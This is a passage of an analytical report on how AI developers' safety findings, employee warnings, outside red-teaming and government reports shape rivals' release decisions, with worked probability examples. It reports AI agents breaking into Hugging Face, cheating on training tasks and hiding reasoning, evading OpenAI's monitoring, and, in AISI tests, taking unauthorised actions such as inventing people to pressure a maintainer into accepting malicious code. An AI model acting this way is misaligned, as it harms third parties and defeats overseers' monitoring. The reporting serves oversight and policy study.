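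Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean asking novices to make weapons. OpenAI instead runs automated tests of related skills, such as solving problems that come up in laboratory work. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed it, staff write a report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. The group only makes recommendations to OpenAI's executives, who make the decision under the oversight of a board committee.

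OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm before release. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, its policy is to "halt further development".

Test scores only inform the decision about a threshold, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls a "holistic judgment". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the Preparedness Framework isn't much of a commitment. Two developers whose models get identical scores could therefore decide differently, and a rival that sees only the decision can't easily tell how much it reflects the model's danger and how much the developer's standards.

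Anthropic took a similar approach in 2025, except that its thresholds triggered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026 for reasons related to its rivals.

### Biological weapons in 2025

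Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 could help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic announced the finding on the day it released the model, so the result changed the safeguards without visibly delaying the release.

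Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned, in the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument is sensible, but rivals learn less from the news that a developer has met a standard when the developer edited that standard just before having to meet it.

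Soon afterward, in June 2025, OpenAI outlined the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On July 17 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, with extra safeguards. It treated the model as High the same day and described the rating as a precaution. OpenAI, too, lacked definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

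"Spurious herding", in which similar companies reach the same threshold separately, is at least as good an explanation as imitation, even though the dates suggest that OpenAI was following Anthropic. OpenAI had warned in February, three months before Anthropic's announcement, that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats.

Google reported in August 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level in tests for the same kind of danger. xAI published no safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. If Anthropic's result had persuaded every developer that models of this generation were dangerous, xAI would probably have explained why Grok 4 was not.

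### Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected companies, including its direct competitor Google, and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

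Anthropic's framework did not require it to restrict the model. The framework's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted the model because its managers thought it was dangerous, and rivals had no published threshold to compare their own models against.

A week later OpenAI offered verified security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions. The important difference from Anthropic's limited release is that OpenAI was giving defenders more hacking ability, while Anthropic was withholding a new model from everybody else. Otherwise, OpenAI's release looks like an imitation of Anthropic's. OpenAI had also been strengthening its safeguards since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

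In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's models, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Defenders had received the original about two months earlier.

### Astra and the words "cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an upcoming model. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It called the evaluations preliminary.

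Some press reports made the claim more firmly than OpenAI did. Axios quoted OpenAI's wording but called it a "designation". On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, but eWeek titled its article *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI itself came to that conclusion on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It had also used previously unknown flaws to build attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first Critical-level model that OpenAI planned to release.

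The wording of an announcement affects how much a rival should learn from it. Suppose the chance that a developer announces it can't rule out a dangerous capability is 95 percent if its model has the capability and 30 percent if it doesn't. The announcement is then about 3.2 times as likely if the danger is real, which makes it as strong as bad news with an accuracy of 0.76 in the worked example. Now suppose the chance that the developer announces a definite crossing is 80 percent if the model has the capability and 5 percent if it doesn't. That announcement is 16 times as likely if the danger is real, equivalent to an accuracy of 0.94. If rivals' models fully shared the danger, the cautious statement would reopen the cascade and the definite one would reverse it. These percentages are invented, but a rival that relied on the eWeek headline in August would have overestimated the strength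 of the evidence.

OpenAI responded to its own uncertain finding by pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also restricted the model's network access and began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring system needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The company also paused some training for two weeks, though that pause followed the Hugging Face incident.

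Whether this satisfied OpenAI's own framework depends on how one reads "cannot rule out". If OpenAI was treating Astra as Critical from August 7, it should have halted development until it had specified a Critical standard for safeguards, but it did not halt all development. If Astra became Critical only on September 1, the new safeguards were already in place, and OpenAI judged them good enough for release that same day. The second reading is convenient for OpenAI, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* favours the first, because it describes the company having treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The September announcement still linked to the 2025 framework, which doesn't specify the Critical standard.

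It is hard to tell which of rivals' actions were responses to Astra. The announcement came 17 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, Meta and Google were dealing with break-ins of their own. Those incidents could explain any new caution in August.

### Caution, or a measure of the gap

A test result can push rivals to move faster as well as warn them, but the biology results probably gave them little reason to hurry. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens, and the leading companies evidently had similar capabilities.

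The cyber results were different, because a model needs much the same skill to break into software as to write it, and customers pay for models that write software well. When OpenAI explained why Astra was dangerous, it also reported that Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far less text to do the same work. On a set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Astra took control far more often than Sol did. A rival company's product team could treat these figures as a target, even if its safety team read them as a warning.

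There is no good evidence that anyone hurried as a result. Four months passed between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's statement on Astra, but large models take months to develop, so Astra may well have been in development already. A rival could have shortened its safety testing without outsiders noticing. Checking this would require the dates when each developer began and finished testing, before and after the announcements, and developers don't usually publish them.

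OpenAI also told its rivals that it would be slower. A White House official told Axios that the company had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. A rival that learned of the delay could spend longer on its own tests or try to get ahead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that publishing safety methods and risk analyses starts a "Race to the Top" among rivals. For example, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and offers no figures. He also concedes that being ahead, which gives a company more influence over its rivals, speeds up the whole field.

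His argument fits the record better for safeguards than for the timing of releases. A rival can add monitoring, classifiers against biological misuse, and restricted access for vetted users without changing its launch date. These count as changes to safeguards on the four-step scale of responses. A rival loses more by delaying, and a capability result gives it less reason to delay, because the result describes what a model could do without safeguards.

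### Rules that allow for rivals' releases

Both companies' frameworks state what may change if a competitor is less careful. Under OpenAI's clause, the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. When the clause appeared in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it, among other points.

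Anthropic's 2026 policy contains recommendations for how the whole industry can keep catastrophic risk low, and more modest plans for Anthropic itself. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. If it goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, partly because rivals' models pose that risk anyway, it has to explain why in a published Risk Report.

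| | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Anthropic, policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | A rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | The industry's overall risk is high, and Anthropic argues that its own models add relatively little |
| What it allows | Weaker safeguards for that type of danger | Continued development or release |
| Main conditions | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, safeguards still stronger than the rival's | A comparison with rivals, an account of the benefits and of efforts to warn the public and press for regulation |
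| Who must approve | Not stated in the clause; executives decide on safeguards generally | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in Anthropic's governance, if the argument plays a major role |
| What the public learns | OpenAI must announce the change | The analysis appears in the Risk Report, possibly with redactions |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter on paper, particularly the promise to stay more protective than the rival. But under a second, less conspicuous provision of its framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same threshold, whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not promise to announce this publicly. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision at OpenAI without anyone invoking the clause that critics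 noticed.

Both companies are reasoning about marginal risk, the extra harm that one more release would do. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the excuse as "you should see the other guy". In the worked example, a developer loses as much from an unsafe release as it gains from a safe one. Suppose that once a rival's unsafe model is out, a second one adds only half as much harm, and the developer counts only that added harm. It then needs only a one-third probability of safety to release, down from one half. To stop a third developer that has bad evidence, public news would need an accuracy of 0.82, up from 0.70. If the added harm is only a fifth as much, the required accuracy is 0.92.

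A developer can follow a rival's release without a cascade, since it may be convinced that the rival's model is dangerous and cite that danger as a reason to release its own. Publishing more evidence of danger does little to counter that argument. News that the rival has added safeguards or withdrawn its model would do more, because it would restore a higher standard for release.

The reasoning is sound for any single release, but the harm from several releases can add up. Suppose the first release of a dangerous model adds 10 units of expected harm and each of the next four adds 2. Each of those four developers can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they add 8 units, nearly as much as the first.

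In its defence, Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make matters worse. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen. Under its earlier, stricter policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI was also concerned that rivals would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Developers would then be following each other's rules for releases as well as the releases themselves.

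Some of Anthropic's clauses, which apply to models that could greatly accelerate AI research, also make caution spread. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match them, delaying if necessary. The word "all" makes the second promise hard to trigger. If four competitors each independently have a 70 percent chance of providing good enough evidence, the chance that all four do is only 24 percent. One secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, though Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

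### The developer as its own examiner

One reason for rivals to discount these results, even when they trust the publisher, is that a weak test can miss a dangerous capability. Anthropic's record of policy changes (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though the company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on a model's capability, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

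Tests also become less decisive as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic was now relying on its staff's opinion instead of a score that competitors could compare with their own.

The developer also chooses the threshold and can move it. Anthropic revised its definition for automated research in April and July 2026 and its definition for new biological and chemical weapons in May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the May and July changes. The company had reasons for each revision. For automated research, it wanted to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration, which it had found difficult to define. But a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic's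 models have become more dangerous since the last report first has to work out whether the definitions have changed.

Developers set thresholds for different dangers. OpenAI's Astra crossed a formal threshold for hacking ability, which had consequences for development and release that OpenAI had written down in advance. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking ability that Mythos Preview could cross. Counting official crossings would therefore make Astra look like the only serious cyber risk.

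On November 9, 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its published account of the model's tests, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research. A day later it told investors that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A competitor that read only one of them would be misled.

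Admitting to a dangerous capability also hurts a company less than admitting to an accident. A company doesn't want customers to hear that its models broke into another company, but a model that is too good at hacking to sell freely sounds like an impressive product. People usually believe bad news that a company publishes about itself because the company had an incentive to hide it, and that incentive is weaker here. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't necessarily exaggerate, since restricting a model costs money and OpenAI had to delay work it wanted to do. But a rival can't tell from the announcement alone how much of it is advertising.

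Outside checks can help. In November 2026, OpenAI began giving independent assessors access from inside the company, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval, but the reviewers may publish their disagreements.

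Outsiders can check some evidence without inside access. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in real software and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they exist without relying on OpenAI's other claims.

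## Warnings from employees and outside evaluators

Employees see a developer's private evidence before outsiders do, so in theory their warnings could break a deployment cascade more easily than any other disclosure. But most public warnings between 2024 and 2026 were opinions about how dangerous AI is, or complaints about how a company was run. The clearest change in a developer's safeguards followed a report from outside evaluators who had spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

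### What employees know and what they publish

In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its main training tasks for about a month. Its staff were producing new tasks faster than its review system could check them for ways a model could cheat. The company had also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. Anthropic published this on August 31. An employee could have made it public four months earlier, which would have given any rival that trained its models in a similar way reason to check its own tasks.

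Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the release schedule required quick testing. This account comes from a letter to OpenAI by 20 House Democrats, who cite *The New York Times*, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The warning was specific and turned out to be right, but it stayed inside OpenAI, so no rival could act on it before the break-in.

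Employees have good reasons not to publish facts like these. Releasing test results, unlike predicting a catastrophe, breaks a confidentiality agreement and risks a lawsuit, and the details might help attackers. Many employees also see only their own part of the work, so they may have only a general impression.

A general warning from an employee is weak evidence partly because large companies have many employees who might give one. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in public protest in a given year if the company's models are safe, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if they are unsafe. The probability of at least one such resignation is then 86 percent if the models are safe and nearly 100 percent if they are unsafe. Learning that at least one employee has resigned in protest should therefore raise the estimated probability of danger only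 slightly, by as much as bad news with an accuracy of 0.54 would. A leaked test result can be much stronger evidence because others can check it, regardless of who leaked it.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

The Decoder, citing Vox, reported that at least seven employees working on the safety of future, more general AI left OpenAI in the months after November 2023. OpenAI had dismissed two of them over alleged leaks. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety staff had left by August 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who resigned, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks.

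The facts that outsiders could check were about OpenAI's conduct, and none of the warnings gave rivals a test result. In May 2024 Vox published exit agreements under which departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the clauses. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that Leike's team never received the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

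In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they don't have to share, and that confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
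- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI had in effect already begun to meet the signatories' first request when it dropped its exit clauses. No leading developer is known to have accepted their last request, which would have done the most to make private evidence public. Releases continued, but the signatories hadn't asked anyone to delay one. They wanted employees to be able to warn the public in future if they saw a danger, and didn't report a particular danger themselves.

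### The pacing letter of July 2026

A week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that research if necessary.

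The AI workers had not yet asked any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also reported no new test results, so rivals could check only the list of names.

Each developer still learned from the names that senior people at its rivals were worried, and knew that its rivals had learned the same about it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Such information matters in the models where a developer would hold back if it expected others to do the same.

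It is harder to tell how much independent judgment the 1,171 signatures reflect. An employee who sees that his chief executive and half his team have signed may add his name without thinking much about the question, so the signatures could themselves be partly the result of a cascade.

No developer is known to have slowed down because of the letter. In its August 31 statement, Anthropic distinguished between putting safety before speed inside one company and coordinating the pace of the whole field, and it called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible. The pauses it described were internal, and it linked them to its own safety problems, not to the letter. On August 28, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

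That is consistent with the letter, whose signatories had written that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Common knowledge that everyone is worried doesn't remove this pressure. A developer also needs some way to check that its rivals are slowing down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within about two days.

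Coxon quit two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he is less likely to have been exaggerating to promote Anthropic. Current employees also backed him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

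Hubinger helps lead the work in question, so his remark about the missing plan was the closest anyone came to revealing private evidence. The rest was mostly familiar. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Hubinger's 10 percent was also close to the typical answer AI researchers gave to a 2022 survey question about losing control of advanced AI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but still considered it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models.

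A rival may learn more from Coxon's complaint about how the companies behave than from his prediction. In the worked example, a third developer whose own evidence is bad has an estimate of 0.70 after the first two releases. Suppose an insider then reveals that one of the first two developers ignores bad test results half the time. That developer's release becomes weaker evidence, so the third developer's estimate falls to 0.57. If the insider reveals that both do this, the estimate falls to 0.42 and the third developer holds back, although nobody has published anything new about danger.

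Coxon accused both companies but gave no example of either ignoring a bad result, and rivals had probably already suspected some carelessness. Competitive pressure could also cancel the effect, since a loss of only 0.2 from waiting would be enough to make the third developer release anyway.

Members of Congress reacted faster than usual. Dozens called for action within three days, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the election. One senior Democrat said anonymously that extreme predictions like Coxon's usually undermine the credibility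 of whoever makes them. According to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), President Trump largely brushed off the concerns.

Within three days of the post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing development, possibly with other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On September 12, the heads of the leading labs publicly endorsed a slower pace. No developer is known to have attributed a particular safeguard or delay to Coxon's warning.

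The timing makes it plausible that Coxon had some influence, but Anthropic also disclosed its fourth break-in that week, and an election was eight weeks away. Executives already knew most of what Coxon told them about the risk, so any influence he had probably came from changing what they expected lawmakers, customers and one another to do next.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several developers to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

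In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no details. The company later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

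Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI said it dismissed Wang because she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message.

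Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the researchers may not have seen all of it. Disappearing messages could be a sign of a leak, but security-conscious people also use them routinely.

The letter's main technical warning was that developers are losing the ability to monitor their best models. Korbak had investigated why written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour in models of Astra's class. The three researchers urged the industry against changes that would weaken monitoring further. Rivals could have learned most of this elsewhere, since OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and its chief scientist had described the same trend. The researchers denied leaking information for an earlier article in *The Information* about a supposed technique behind Astra, and said the article had damaged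 their work on limits across companies.

The dismissals may have deprived rivals of more information than they got from the letter. Balesni's negotiations let developers privately compare what they knew about monitoring. Even if OpenAI had good grounds in these three cases, other employees may now avoid such contacts because they don't know which ones it will punish.

Silence from employees is less reassuring when they are unlikely to report problems. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30 percent chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem, and a 50 percent chance that staff would reveal such a problem within a year. After a year without revelations, the chance of a hidden problem falls to 18 percent. If the chance that staff would reveal it were only 10 percent, the chance of a hidden problem would fall only to 28 percent.

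The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside evaluators. That doesn't seem to have happened. METR published a critical report on OpenAI three weeks after the firings became public, and independent assessors began working inside the company in November. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and gave him until November 13 to reply.

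### Outside evaluators with inside access

METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* on October 22, 2026. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could act without being noticed. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI named cheating on such tasks as one of the causes of the Hugging Face break-in.

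*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, states that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is a change to safeguards, the third step on the scale of responses. OpenAI had been strengthening its monitoring since July and might have closed this gap without METR. But the new policy closely matches the gap, so the testing probably had some effect.

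OpenAI's employees had complained about poor monitoring months earlier, and executives had answered that the schedule came first. By the time METR looked, there had been a break-in, and OpenAI had invited the testers and could expect the public to read their findings. Any of these circumstances could explain why OpenAI acted this time. Employees who raise the same problem before an accident usually have none of these circumstances in their favor.

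A gap in monitoring also reveals little about how capable a company's models are, so a developer can disclose it without helping competitors catch up. Evidence that research is speeding up is more sensitive. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

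Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have accelerated other developers. This concern is reasonable, since rivals might copy whatever made the research faster. But rivals can still see the estimate and learn that Anthropic is speeding up, which is the information most likely to make them hurry. Without the redacted evidence, they have little way to tell whether the same thing is happening, or soon will, in their own companies.

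METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's statement to investors about its threshold for automated research came five days after METR's assessment, but it isn't known whether METR's work contributed to the statement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want more outside review. Anthropic planned to have METR independently examine its own break-ins, and OpenAI's Altman promised on September 12 to give evaluators ongoing access like employees have. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, questioned whether the companies agreed on what "embedded third-party evaluators" meant.

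For rivals, the most important detail is who decides what the evaluators may publish. If the developer can block a finding, rivals learn only slightly more from the evaluators' silence than from the developer's. If the evaluators can still announce that a finding has been blocked, rivals know there is something to worry about, even without the details.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has given employees specific protection since January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. EU rules against retaliation have covered reports about the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

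| | California's SB 53 | EU channel and whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act |
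| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Their employer or the authorities; the public only under certain conditions |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many useful warnings fall short of that. An employee who thinks that test monitoring is poor, for example, might struggle to show reasonable cause to believe it creates such a danger. The second ground may help more, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee can report a broken promise without proving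 that it could lead to a disaster, although a vague framework gives employees less to report.

The 2026 cases fit these rules poorly. Coxon trained models, so he probably wasn't in a protected job, and he addressed the public instead of a regulator. The three dismissed researchers worked on safety and probably qualified, but SB 53 doesn't list METR or Redwood Research as recipients of protected reports. METR's own staff aren't employees of the developers they examine, so SB 53 doesn't protect them if a developer cuts off their access. The EU rules cover more kinds of workers and sometimes public statements, such as when the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much they would help a dismissed employee of an American company in California.

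Neither law gives rivals much new information. An employee's confidential report of a danger to the attorney general may lead to an investigation, but other developers won't know to check their own models. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports received. It will be anonymised and aggregated, which protects employees but probably leaves out the details a rival would need.

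## Government warnings and orders

Governments can see evidence from several competing developers at once, and they can stop a release regardless of what the developer believes. In 2026 Britain published its most alarming test findings within a week. The United States mostly intervened in private, and its interventions delayed far more work than any government warning seems to have.

### How an order differs from a warning

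A warning works only by changing what developers believe, whereas an order changes what they stand to gain or lose. As shown earlier, competitive pressure that makes waiting cost c lowers a developer's release bar to (1 − c)/2. If the developer also expects a penalty, f, for releasing against an order, the bar becomes

(1 + f − c)/2

With pressure of 0.6 and no penalty, the bar is 0.2. An expected penalty of 0.6 raises it back to 0.5, even though nobody has learned anything new about safety. If the order binds every rival, a smaller penalty is enough, because a developer that waits no longer loses customers to them.

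A government request falls between a warning and an order. A developer may legally refuse it, but f is already above zero if the developer expects an order to follow.

Orders also make developers' behaviour harder to interpret. A developer that holds back a release after a warning has probably started using its own evidence again, but holding back under an order reveals nothing about the developer's evidence.

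### The British report of August 2026

According to Country News, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, which developers let it access under voluntary agreements. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later.

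AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking challenges on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

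Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures don't reliably rank the models, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The five clean records are also weak evidence. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each of those models had about nine, and a model that misbehaved as rarely as Sol would get through nine runs without incident 77 percent of the time.

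AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent think it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Like the July incidents, this misbehaviour was better evidence about tests than about products.

The unauthorised actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests by then. AISI admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since begun auditing its past tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

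There is little evidence that any developer changed course because of the report. A second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra three days later. Axios listed the British findings as background, but OpenAI said it paused the work because of Astra's hacking ability. Anthropic's later rules for outside testers address open internet access and tasks that agents may be unable to solve, two of the faults AISI had admitted. But the companies' own incidents had exposed the same faults, so AISI may not have influenced the rules.

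### Warnings about Chinese models, and a report by many governments

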